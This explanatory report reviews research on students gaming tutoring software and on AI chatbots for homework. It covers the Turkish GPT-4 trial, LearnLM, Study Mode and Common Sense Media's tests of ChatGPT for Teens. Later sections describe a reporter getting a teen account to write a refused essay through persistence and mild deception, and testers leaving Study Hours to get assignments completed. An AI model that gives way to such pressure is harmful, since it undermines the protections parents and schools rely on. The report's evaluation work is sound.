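Researchers have had some success in adjusting help automatically. In *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, Pavlik and Koedinger looked for a general rule for how much help to give. They noted that adapting to the individual student had already worked for the timing of practice and the fading of worked examples. In fading, the software leaves more of the steps for the student to fill in as she improves. With equations, she might first read a complete solution, then get one with the last line missing, then one with only the first line, and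 finally a bare problem. Each example combines an answer with a question, so she doesn't have to choose between them. They thought similar work was still needed for other choices, such as when to give feedback.

### Clicking through to the answer

The calculation assumes that the tutor decides what the student sees. In most tutoring software the student also has some control, and researchers have more than twenty years of evidence about how students use that control.

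Much of that evidence comes from Cognitive Tutors, programs that check each step of a student's work in algebra or geometry. By 2004, about 5% of US middle and high schools used them. A student who asks for help first gets a general hint. If she keeps asking, the hints become more specific, and the last one, called the bottom-out hint, gives the answer. The designers meant students to stop as soon as a hint was enough, but many clicked through the sequence without reading it, which Aleven and Koedinger called help abuse. When Aleven and colleagues analysed a geometry tutor, they classed 72% of students' actions as unproductive, including both help abuse and the opposite error of not asking for a hint when they needed one.

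In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues measured how much such behaviour might harm learning. They followed 70 students aged about 12 to 14 through a two-lesson unit on scatterplots. Two observers watched each student for 20 seconds at a time, in a fixed order and out of the corner of an eye, so that students wouldn't know who was being watched. They recorded whether the student was working, chatting, idle or "gaming the system". Gaming included clicking quickly through the hints and entering 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the program accepted a number.

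Students spent only 3% of their time gaming the tutor and 11% chatting about other things, yet gaming was the only off-task behaviour with a statistically significant link to lower scores on the final test. Chatting loses a student some time, but a student who games the tutor goes through the problems without doing the thinking they were meant to prompt.

The eight students who gamed most scored 44% on the final test, against 78% for those the observers never saw gaming. The frequent gamers had known much less at the start, so Baker and colleagues compared them with 24 students who had done just as badly on the first test but never gamed. Those students' scores rose from 7% to 68%, while the frequent gamers' scores rose from 8% to 44%. With only eight frequent gamers, that difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.10). But across all the students, the link between gaming and lower scores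 remained significant after the researchers allowed for prior knowledge and general achievement. *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*, a later paper, reports that frequent gamers learned 38% less, after adjusting for their scores on the first test.

This study was observational, so it can't prove that gaming caused the lower scores. Some students may have gamed because they had already given up on the topic, and would have learned little anyway. Baker and colleagues thought helplessness, or a focus on getting answers right, explained the behaviour better than lack of interest did. Later work supports part of this explanation. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* reports that gaming tends to go with frustration more than with general disengagement. Gaming also predicts lower state test scores and lower college enrolment. A few minutes of clicking through hints can't plausibly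 keep anyone out of college, so those links probably reflect wider difficulties at school.

Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, argued that some students skip the vague hints because they want a concrete solution to study, so going straight to the answer isn't always abuse. If Sweller and Cooper were right about beginners, this is sensible. Shih and colleagues used the times recorded in the software's logs to separate good uses of the final hint from bad ones. Their model predicted how much students learned, and it detected behaviour related to self-explanation. A student who stops to think about the answer may be explaining it to themselves, as Chi's best physics students did.

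The same click can therefore mean different things. EdSurge's *When Asking for Help Hurts Learning* (2015) describes a study of 38 students and more than 6,000 steps in a geometry tutor. The study used an algorithm to try to identify desirable requests for help from the student's skill, time spent on the step and recent actions. A request counted as desirable if the student probably couldn't have solved the step alone. ChatGPT's homework reminder may have to rely on a similar judgement based on a single sentence.

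This research predicts that some students will press an answer button, such as Study Mode's "Show me the answer" option, before they have tried the problem. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10 to 40% of students game tutoring software at least some of the time. There is reason to expect a larger share at home. In the classrooms Baker and colleagues studied, a teacher was present, and a student who gamed her way through a problem only got another one. A teenager who gets ChatGPT to finish her worksheet gets free time instead.

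The students who press the button may also have the most to lose. In Baker and colleagues' study, every student who often gamed the system had started with a low score. Those students had the most reason to see a worked solution but seemed the least likely to study it. Taking the button away would leave them stuck. As well as requiring an attempt first, a tutor could set a similar problem straight after the solution, as Sweller and Cooper did. Trials of AI tutors would need to test whether this works with a chatbot, since students can argue with a chatbot in ways the older software didn't allow.

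Advice alone may do little to change students' habits. LearnLab researchers built software to teach students better habits of asking for help, but *Roll help seeking principle* reports that they hadn't achieved the effect they wanted under any conditions. They suspected that students who skipped hints lacked motivation more than knowledge. Likewise, a teenager who dismisses the homework reminder probably already knows she is skipping the work.

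## Experiments on AI tutors that guide and chatbots that answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct comparison so far of a chatbot that answers maths questions with one that gives hints. The experiment, run at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, also compared both chatbots with having no AI. *PNAS* published the study in 2025.

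### Better practice scores, worse exam scores

The researchers ran four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes, with nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11. In each session, the teacher went over a topic the class had already studied, and the students then worked on practice problems. At the end of the session, they took an exam without help, with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

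Each class was randomly assigned to one of three groups, which differed only in what students could use during practice. One group had textbooks and notes. Another had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The model was given the problem and instructed to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions. The last group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with much stricter instructions. It had to ask for the student's own work before helping, start with as little information as possible and never give the full solution. For every problem, teachers also added the correct solution and a list of likely mistakes to its instructions.

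Adding the adjusted differences in the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, to the textbook group's averages gives these scores:

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with the textbook group, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about five points out of 100.

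The most likely reason is that students copied answers. Their most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and they could earn marks in practice by copying an answer they didn't understand. Arithmetic errors in GPT Base's solutions also lowered practice scores about as much as faulty logic did, although a student who was reading the solutions should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. It is less likely that students did worse because GPT Base taught them bad maths. It was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, but students did no worse on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to solve with faulty logic.

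Students who had used GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less than the others, and those who had used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

GPT Tutor prevented the loss. Its students sent more messages, spent 13% more time with the chatbot than GPT Base's students did, and increasingly tried the problems themselves, but they did no better on the exam than students with a textbook. The margin of error runs from about three points worse to two points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

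Withholding answers may not explain the difference between the two chatbots, because GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and GPT Base didn't. A chatbot in 2026 would get nearly all of these problems right, which makes copying more rewarding but also gives students who want to study a solution a correct one. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, Bastani and colleagues estimated an exam loss of 3.5 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The harm may therefore differ in size with current models.

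These students also weren't doing homework. A teacher and a staff member kept them off other websites, and their practice scores counted towards their grades. GPT Tutor had no answer button and was instructed to ignore attempts to override its instructions. Most of the students also had support elsewhere: 72% got help with homework, 62% had a private tutor and 77% had two parents with college degrees, so the trial can't show how well GPT Tutor would serve a student with nobody else to ask.

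### Answers that come with explanations

A more recent experiment favoured giving the answer immediately. Cao and colleagues (2026) had 199 US college students practise applying a principle of teaching design, with feedback from OpenAI's GPT-5. Some students received the correct answer and an explanation straight away. Others received encouragement, then prompts and hints, and finally the answer. According to Walker, Fesler and colleagues' summary in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a research review from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, the students who got the answer straight away scored higher on the test afterwards. Those who got hints first felt more encouraged and independent, put in more mental effort and resubmitted their work more often.

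This result fits the research on worked examples, and it is the best experimental evidence against a rule of always giving hints first. It conflicts with the Turkish result less than it seems to, because Cao's students got answers with explanations as feedback on work they had submitted, while GPT Base would solve a problem for someone who hadn't started it.

The explanation seems to matter for teenagers too. Blasco and Charisi (2025) gave 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain one hour with a chatbot. Students who saw step-by-step reasoning performed better than those who saw only the solution. In a separate comparison, a chatbot that asked Socratic questions increased engagement, but students found it less helpful than one that answered directly.

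Students may not need a conversation to learn from AI help. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested maths help that ChatGPT had written in advance. Among 274 participants, those who received it improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Students who received help written by human tutors improved slightly less, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. None of the students had a chatbot to talk to, so they could not persuade one to finish their work.

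Ordinary ChatGPT can also help students who mostly use it for explanations. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Only some of the students could use AI for this, and none could use it in the tests, which they took straight afterwards and again about a week later.

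Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than students without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they still scored 3.9 points higher than the other group, which averaged 50.0%, although the evidence for this smaller gain is weaker (p = 0.068). Some students broke the rules on the first test, which might account for about a fifth of the initial gain. The researchers found no violations on the later test.

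How the Middlebury students used ChatGPT, as recorded in its logs, helps explain the contrast with Turkey. They most often asked it to explain concepts. Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of those who used AI as working with it, 9% as having it do the work and 27% as doing both. Students who had it do the work submitted better essays in the first session, but they no longer had an advantage when they wrote another without AI a week later. The students chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who had it do the work may have differed in other ways, and there were probably fewer than ten of them.

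The time limit also matters, because everyone at Middlebury had the same 35 minutes. A student who saved time on writing could spend it on reading. In a Brazilian experiment, Barcaui (2025) let 85 undergraduates decide how long to spend preparing a presentation. Those with ChatGPT reported spending 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for those without it, and scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Like the Brazilian students, a teenager doing homework doesn't have to use the time she saves to study.

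Asking a chatbot for explanations isn't always better than ordinary study. Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 students in England, aged 14 and 15, study two passages. Some took notes, some used a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and some did both, all with instructions to read actively. Students understood and remembered more when they took notes, with or without the chatbot, than when they used the chatbot alone, but they preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. Taking notes makes students decide what matters and put it into words, and a chatbot can do both for them. GPT-3.5 was an old model when the study came out, but a better model would still leave students less of that work to do.

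### Guidance with an adult in the room

The trials in schools are more encouraging about AI tutors, but in most of them a teacher or human tutor was closely involved.

In May and June 2025, Eedi, an online maths platform used in British schools, tested LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools. When students got a multiple-choice question wrong, some received a hint written in advance. Others chatted with a tutor, and the platform chose at random whether the tutor was a person or LearnLM. LearnLM had instructions to ask Socratic questions and not reveal the answer, and a human tutor checked each of its messages before the student saw it.

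| Result after a wrong answer | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the answer on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any further question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the closest to an unassisted test, because students answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. LearnLM clearly beat the written hint. Its lead over human tutors is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead.

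None of the students were given the answer, since even the written hints only prompted them to think again. The trial therefore shows that a guided conversation can work better than a fixed hint, but it didn't test whether guidance works better than a worked solution.

The tutors sent 74% of LearnLM's messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in more than 3,600 drafts. The most common reason for their edits was pace, at 44%. LearnLM would keep asking questions after a student had run out of patience, or ask her to explain an answer she already understood. One tutor recalled that "quite often the students just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question. Study Mode has no human tutor to notice this, and a frustrated teenager can leave it or choose "Show me the answer".

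Teachers played a larger part in two trials in West Africa. In Nigeria, a World Bank team studied after-school English classes in which teachers guided students' sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot. The LearnLM team lists this study among those suggesting that AI can teach effectively. In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI tested Gemini's Guided Learning, the closest rival to Study Mode, with 1,423 maths students in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers used it in half their maths lessons. They set objectives, gave students starting prompts and led class discussions, while students worked in pairs. Maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching, enough to move an average student ahead of about 60% of the comparison group.

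That is a substantial gain for eight weeks, but it is the effect of the whole package of lessons. A student using Guided Learning alone would have no partner, no class discussion and no objective from the teacher. Students who were already stronger at maths gained more, which is a concern if the aim is to help those who have fallen behind.

At university level, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a benefit when teachers plan how students will use AI. Each instructor wrote a proposal explaining the intended use and why it might help. The researchers measured learning only in courses with verifiable procedures to stop students using AI during assessments. They dropped ten classes that didn't meet this standard, leaving 44 classes with 4,768 students.

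The largest school trial had less positive results. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 US schools, who all practised maths on the same software. Some also had an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations. These students worked more slowly and completed fewer questions, and a later test showed that they had learned no more overall than students without the tutor. Any benefit from the tutor's help did not outweigh the loss of practice.

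Only one of these experiments used AI for homework itself. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor in Schools Can Improve Learning Outcomes* (2024) describes a trial in four high school language classes, where some students had sessions with GPT-4 instead of their usual homework. They made greater progress in grammar, were more engaged and wanted to continue. Four classes are too few to support firm conclusions. The sessions were also the homework, so students had no separate worksheet to ask the chatbot to finish.

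### Trials of Study Mode

In the launch announcement for ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI wrote that its own early evaluation of tools like Study Mode had shown "promising gains in student performance", but it gave no figures and didn't link to a study. It almost certainly meant the randomised study of Study Mode described in its March post, *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), which uses the same phrase.

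OpenAI tested Study Mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. It assigned one group to study with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Two other groups got different versions of Study Mode. The students had a session of about 40 minutes before each exam, and OpenAI adjusted the results for their earlier quiz scores and study habits.

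In microeconomics, students with Study Mode scored about 15% higher, in relative terms, than the group without AI. If that group had averaged 60 points, the Study Mode students would have averaged about 69. In neuroscience, the Study Mode groups scored slightly higher, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI said technical and onboarding problems had reduced some students' study time in that subject.

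"Promising gains" is a generous summary, because scores rose in only one of the two subjects. OpenAI said the results were early and its analysis was still under way. It did not publish the size of each group or a margin of error. The design was demanding in that OpenAI counted everyone it had offered Study Mode, including students who barely used it. This gives a more realistic estimate than counting only the keen students.

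The more serious limitation is that none of the groups used ordinary ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether students learn more from Study Mode's questions than from direct answers and explanations. The participants were also college students preparing for an exam. With no assignment to hand in, they had little reason to ask for a finished one.

OpenAI concluded that exam scores miss too much, and announced new measures to track students' persistence, motivation and recall over time. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works. That suspicion is reasonable, although the measures could also reveal harm that a single exam would miss, such as students giving up sooner. OpenAI is developing them with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative, and planned to study nearly 20,000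 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. The results will be more useful if they include tests taken without AI alongside OpenAI's own ratings of students' conversations.

In an independent trial, Kao and colleagues (2025) divided 90 tenth-graders at a Taiwanese high school into three groups for inquiry activities. One group worked with Study Mode's Socratic prompts and feedback, one got feedback from classmates, and one got neither. The Study Mode students scored higher than both other groups on argumentation and critical thinking. They also reported more confidence and engagement, but were no better at regulating their own learning.

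This result needs repeating because each condition had only about 30 students, but it is some evidence that Study Mode can help teenagers with arguments as well as equations. Kao and colleagues didn't include ordinary ChatGPT either, and that is what a teenager gets when she ignores the homework reminder.

### Making students wait or try first

Experiments on making students wait for help, or attempt the task before getting it, have had mixed results.

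Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 97 US graduate students to write hints for debugging computer code. Students who could see the AI's hints only after submitting their own wrote better hints than those without AI, but the groups did equally well on the test afterwards. Fischer and colleagues (2025) gave 334 university students in Germany 25 minutes to study economics. Those who could use a chatbot from the start learned more than those who had to wait ten minutes, and students with only a textbook learned the least. However, the wait left students only 15 minutes to use the chatbot.

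Rotter and colleagues (2026) used software to determine when each of 105 university students in Spain could consult a chatbot during reading tasks. This led to higher scores than unrestricted access did, but not significantly higher than having no chatbot.

The work students must do after getting help may matter more. In the large US trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, some students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. For these students, the AI tutor improved performance on one of the practised items, but not on the broader measure of learning. It produced no such gain for students without the requirement. The requirement worked somewhat like the similar problem that followed each of Sweller and Cooper's worked examples. But the gain was narrow, and none of these experiments tested an answer button followed by a new problem, so the idea is promising but unproven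 for Study Mode.

### Practice with nobody watching

Closely supervised experiments can't show how often students would use AI to avoid the work when alone. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, maths software that US students use from grade 5 to college. They compared text problems, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with graph-based problems, which were harder to enter.

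After ChatGPT's release, older students began spending less time on text problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering text problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would take a student from 80% right to 75%, or from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 3 to 1.

The researchers didn't observe anyone using AI, and something else may have changed how students handled text problems. But the timing, the type of problem and the pattern under supervision are all consistent with students copying answers. Rismanchian called this "cognitive surrender" in an article on FutureEd's website, and worried that it extends to writing and science.

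*The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a Brown University course that banned AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm. The professor then announced a supervised final exam, and the average fell to 49%, even though many students had dropped the course. The exams covered different material, so AI can't account for the whole gap, but the drop does show how little a take-home score may reveal about what a student can do unaided.

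### What the Stanford review found

Most research on AI in education can't establish cause and effect. By the end of June 2026, Stanford's research collection held 1,686 papers. In their review, Walker and colleagues identified 52 with strong causal evidence, 20 from an earlier edition and 32 new ones. The collection also includes surveys, descriptive studies and reviews, so the other papers weren't necessarily poor. Of the 52 papers, 42 examined tools for students. Only five of the new student studies took place in US schools, and the earlier edition included none.

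The review by Walker and colleagues found that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use helped consistently. Among the new studies of tools meant to support learning, they cite nine with immediate gains and four with none. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reported the review for Education Week under a headline that the answer "isn't so simple". Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, was harsher, writing for Chalkbeat that most AI tools don't help students learn, which is a stronger claim than those counts support.

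The reviewers also became less confident about guidance. The March edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots with teaching safeguards showed more promise than general ones. By November, the Stanford team had added Cao's trial, in which immediate answers did better. The team had also added a German experiment by Fütterer and colleagues with 241 students in grades 7 to 9, in which prompts about learning strategies or the value of the subject produced no more learning than a standard chatbot.

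Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may explain the difference. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with solutions and likely mistakes for each problem, while Cao's chatbot generated its own hints. Study Mode also has to generate its own hints, because OpenAI can't know in advance which worksheet a student will upload. A current model can usually work out the solution, but it may not predict a particular class's misconceptions as well as their teacher can.

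Other summaries are more optimistic. Deming read 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. The proportions were similar among the 14 studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, which suggests that unpublished failures aren't skewing the count much. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. But the tools differed so much that the average is little help in deciding whether a homework chatbot should give answers. Combined results in this field also call for caution. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported on an audit that found serious flaws in such analyses, all of which had reached favourable conclusions.

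Susanna Loeb, who co-wrote the review, leads Stanford's SCALE Initiative, which is helping OpenAI develop its learning measures. The review is hardly promotional, though, and its 52 papers don't include OpenAI's own evaluation of Study Mode.

Walker and colleagues are still uncertain which students benefit most, and results differ between trials. In Sierra Leone, the stronger students gained more. Among university students learning to program, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) found that unrestricted ChatGPT widened the gap between those who knew little at the start and those who knew more. But when Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 770 Taiwanese high school students an AI tutor, adapting the order of problems to each student helped beginners and students at less selective schools the most.

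None of the 52 studies randomly assigned teenagers to either ordinary ChatGPT or a study mode they could leave at any time, and then tested them without AI. In the Turkish and British trials, students couldn't switch off the guidance, and an adult was there to keep them working. A teenager doing homework alone the night before it's due can press a button to get the answer. Even if Study Mode teaches well, how much she benefits depends on how often she chooses to stay in it.

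## Tests of the homework features after launch

Almost all the public evidence on how ChatGPT for Teens handles homework comes from Common Sense Media, which published its risk assessment of the product on 7 October 2026. With Study Mode off, its testers asked for a finished assignment 80 times and got one every time. A reporter who tried the product at its launch had found it slightly harder to get finished work.

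### An essay on The Crucible

*ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a test by Joshua Nelken-Zitser of Business Insider, who opened an account as a fictional 15-year-old and compared its replies with those on an adult account. He asked for an 800-word essay, due the next day, on the biggest themes in Arthur Miller's *The Crucible*. ChatGPT wrote it on the adult account and refused on the teenager's. When he pushed back a little, it gave him a 608-word "model essay" and encouraged him to revise it before handing it in. He kept going and got 776 words, with about as much detail as the adult version. He credited patience and "a little deception" for his success.

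A hard algebra question from the SAT, a US college admissions test, took no persuasion. ChatGPT gave effectively the same solution on both accounts.

"Dismal failure" was a hasty verdict, since one reporter had tried one essay and one equation on a product that was a day old. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nelken-Zitser that the company was still working on the feature, which "is just rolling out today". That explanation seems fair, since Common Sense Media later found that OpenAI had switched the teen features on gradually and released some of them more than four weeks after announcing them.

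But the trial had one strength, its comparison with an adult account. If the same model was answering on both accounts, any difference in the replies probably came from the teen settings. With those settings, a student had to send a few extra messages to get an essay but could get an algebra solution without any extra messages.

On launch day Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky, writing for Common Sense Media, welcomed the idea of a separate experience for minors but wanted evidence that this one worked. They asked how easily a student could get past the homework reminder, how often ChatGPT's answers would look great but be only partly right, and how well OpenAI could detect teenagers who gave a false age or didn't log in. In its autumn tests, the group answered the first question and part of the third. The testers used registered accounts, so they didn't find out what happens when a student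 logs out, and they reported whether ChatGPT finished the homework but not how good the work was.

### Eighty requests for finished homework

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute was already testing ChatGPT when OpenAI announced the teen version. Its first round of tests ran from 13 July to 17 August. It repeated the same prompts between 25 August and 28 September, after checking that the teen features were active on its new accounts.

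To test the homework features, the testers used two accounts in each round, one for a supposed 13-year-old with a linked parent and one for a supposed 17-year-old without a linked parent. They left the settings at their defaults and gave no custom instructions.

The testers did 40 runs on each account using two assignments, an eighth-grade problem set on the Pythagorean theorem and a high school history writing prompt. They attached the assignment file and asked ChatGPT to complete it.

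After the launch, with Study Mode off, the homework reminder appeared in 91% of the 80 runs. ChatGPT completed the assignment in all of them, compared with about 80% before the launch.

ChatGPT was therefore good at recognising shortcuts, but the redirection OpenAI had announced made no difference to testers who ignored it. The announcement's softer wording, that ChatGPT "can guide" a teenager who asks for a quick answer, describes the product more accurately.

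The assessment's overall rating, "Unacceptable Risk", was based mainly on missed referrals to crisis support, parental alerts that rarely arrived and replies that still sounded like a friend's, so it is a poor measure of the homework features. Common Sense Media judged that academic shortcuts were highly likely and would cause moderate harm. It rated the product "High Risk" for effectiveness, partly because testers could get around Study Mode in every configuration they tried.

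### How far the result reaches

ChatGPT complied with all 80 requests, so its true compliance rate for these prompts, on these accounts, in those weeks, was probably above 96%, though not necessarily 100%. If the rate were 96%, ChatGPT would comply with 80 requests in a row in only about 4% of such tests.

That figure applies to only two assignments, which the testers submitted repeatedly. Forty repeats are good evidence of how consistently ChatGPT treats a particular worksheet, but no evidence of how it treats a lab report. Even if ChatGPT would complete only half of all the assignments teachers set, there would be a one-in-four chance that it would complete both of two picked at random.

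The real refusal rate is probably well below half. Nelken-Zitser got both an algebra solution and a literature essay from the product, although it refused his first request. The two assignments are quite different, since algebra has right answers and the essay asks for the student's own writing. Nobody has published a test covering language exercises, science reports, programming or take-home exams.

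The requests were also very blunt. A student who uploads a whole worksheet and asks ChatGPT to complete it makes her intention obvious. Her intention is harder to detect if she types in the questions one at a time, or asks for "an example paragraph" on the topic her teacher set, and the reminder might appear much less often in those cases.

The reminder could also appear when it shouldn't. A student may have done the problem set herself and want to compare answers, or may be revising from an old worksheet that nobody will mark. The tests included no honest requests like these, so they didn't measure false alarms. The 91% is only the share of attempted shortcuts that triggered the reminder. A student who sees the reminder every time she checks her work will soon learn to dismiss it.

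The largest gap in the tests is that the testers posed as teenagers who had already decided to ignore the reminder, while a real teenager might accept it. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes the method as simulating how young people use AI. A simulation can show what ChatGPT does after each choice, but not how many students would make each choice.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that number. Let *a* be the share of teenagers who accept the reminder when they see it, and assume that all of them then stick with the guidance. The share of shortcut requests that end in a finished assignment is

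1 − 0.91 × *a*.

About 15% of students engage with Khan Academy's optional tutor. If the same share accept here, ChatGPT still finishes 86% of the assignments. If half accept, it finishes about 55%. The reminder would then be a considerable success, but the testers would still have recorded 80 out of 80.

OpenAI could settle this from its own logs, but it hasn't released the number. Common Sense Media complains that the company has published no safety data on individual features that would let parents, schools or independent evaluators check its launch claims.

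### More compliant than in July

Oddly, ChatGPT completed more homework after OpenAI added features meant to discourage this. If "about 80%" before the launch means 64 of 80 runs, ChatGPT left roughly 16 assignments unfinished in the summer and none in the autumn, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The teen settings may not explain it either. The two rounds were weeks apart, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the new settings from that of any change to the underlying model in between. The accounts were also new. A model update that made ChatGPT generally more likely to follow instructions would have produced the same pattern on an adult's account.

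The reminder may also have made ChatGPT less likely to withhold answers on its own. In July, ChatGPT sometimes withheld them when it received a worksheet. In September, a student who saw the offer of tutoring and continued had already chosen not to take it, so there may have been less reason for the model to withhold the answers. This is a guess, and testing it would require running the same requests on the same model with and without the reminder.

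Robbie Torney, who directs the group's AI programmes, concluded more modestly that the teen version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one, on homework or on the other promises he thought parents would take from the announcement (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). This is about right for students who ignore the reminder, but those who accept it get something new, because students previously had to find Study Mode on their own.

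The uncertainty about why ChatGPT was more compliant affects only the comparison. In any case, a teenager who used it in September and ignored the reminder could expect it to do the assignment.

### The answer option in Study Mode

The testers also ran the assignments with Study Mode on. On the 13-year-old's account, during Study Hours set by a parent, the "Show me the answer" option appeared in 43% of responses. On the 17-year-old's account, where the tester had turned on Study Mode directly, it appeared in 90%. If one response was counted per run, those figures would be 17 and 36 out of 40.

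The tests can't show whether OpenAI offers the shortcut less often to younger students or during a parent's Study Hours, because the accounts differed in age, in whether they had a linked parent and in how Study Mode came on. Of these differences, age looks the least likely to explain the results, because Common Sense Media found no meaningful difference between the 13- and 17-year-old experiences in any of its sets of prompts.

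When testers picked another option, ChatGPT typically took them through the work. This is the most favourable homework result in the assessment, and the coverage mostly overlooked it. Study Mode usually did what OpenAI said it would do for a student who wanted to be taught. However, the group gives no percentage and does not judge how good the teaching was. A tutor can ask a question at every step and still give away most of the essay, as happened in Edutopia's trial.

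Study Hours were less effective. A teenager can leave them from within a chat, and when the testers did so, ChatGPT completed every assignment. Parents can therefore use Study Hours to set how an evening's chats start, but they have little control over how those chats continue.

### Teenagers with adult accounts

Teenagers whom OpenAI takes for adults get none of these features. To see whether age prediction would identify such users, the testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and then used them as young adolescents would. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They mentioned locker combinations, summer camps, middle school coursework and needing lifts from their parents.

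OpenAI never moved any of the accounts to the teen version or asked anyone to verify their age, even after the testers wrote outright that they were 13 and in middle school. ChatGPT acknowledged their age and adjusted some of its replies to suit it.

Presumably the model that writes the replies and the system that classifies accounts work separately, so information available to one may never reach the other. Common Sense Media worries that this could mislead families. A parent who reads a reply addressed to a 13-year-old would reasonably assume that the protections for 13-year-olds are on.

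A week of activity on a handful of new accounts is a limited test. OpenAI says its system considers an account's age and how it is used over time, and about 140 prompts a day across the accounts is hardly normal use. The system might identify a real teenager after a month or two. But OpenAI also says it chooses the more protective setting when evidence is limited, and by that rule a new account whose user claims to be 13 should be an easy case. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) objects that seven days is already a long time for a child to go without the protections. He wants OpenAI to identify teenagers much faster or check ages before giving anyone access.

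Mistakenly giving a teenager the adult version matters less for homework than it first seems. A 15-year-old who is determined to have ChatGPT write her essay will succeed with either version, though in the teen version she has to dismiss a reminder first. The mistake hurts students who would have accepted the reminder, because they never see it. They can still turn on Study Mode by hand, as everyone had to before August, if they know it exists.

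### One set of tests, many articles

Most of the damning reviews of ChatGPT for Teens available in October described the same tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Fowler's article is the easiest to mistake for a separate investigation. He calls the learning protections "flimsy" and cites the 43% figure, but he writes from inside the institute and refers to "our" testers throughout. His article explains the institute's findings and adds no second measurement. The reports from NPR and Futurism also rely on the institute's results.

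Brian X. Chen, a technology columnist, tried the product himself and concluded in The Star's *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried* (2026) that the new mode includes a study tool but still does a user's homework. His column also cites the institute's verdict, so only his own conversations are new evidence. They agree with Nelken-Zitser's trial on the main point. Because both reporters got the same result as the institute, it is less likely that something peculiar to the institute's accounts or assignments produced that result. Their tests don't show how often ChatGPT does the homework.

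The institute has interests that could affect its assessments. Common Sense Media discloses that it receives money from philanthropy and from industry, including companies that make some of the technologies it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial independence. Industry money could bias an assessment in favor of a funder's product or against a competitor's. The group also campaigns for children's online safety, and a product that fails is more useful to a campaign than one that passes.

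These are reasons to want someone else to repeat the work, but not strong reasons to doubt the homework figures, because it's easy to judge whether ChatGPT completed a worksheet. The testers didn't measure how well their judgements agreed, which would matter far more for a rating of how warm or urgent a reply was. Anyone with a teenager's account and a history assignment can check the main finding in a few minutes.

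### OpenAI's replies

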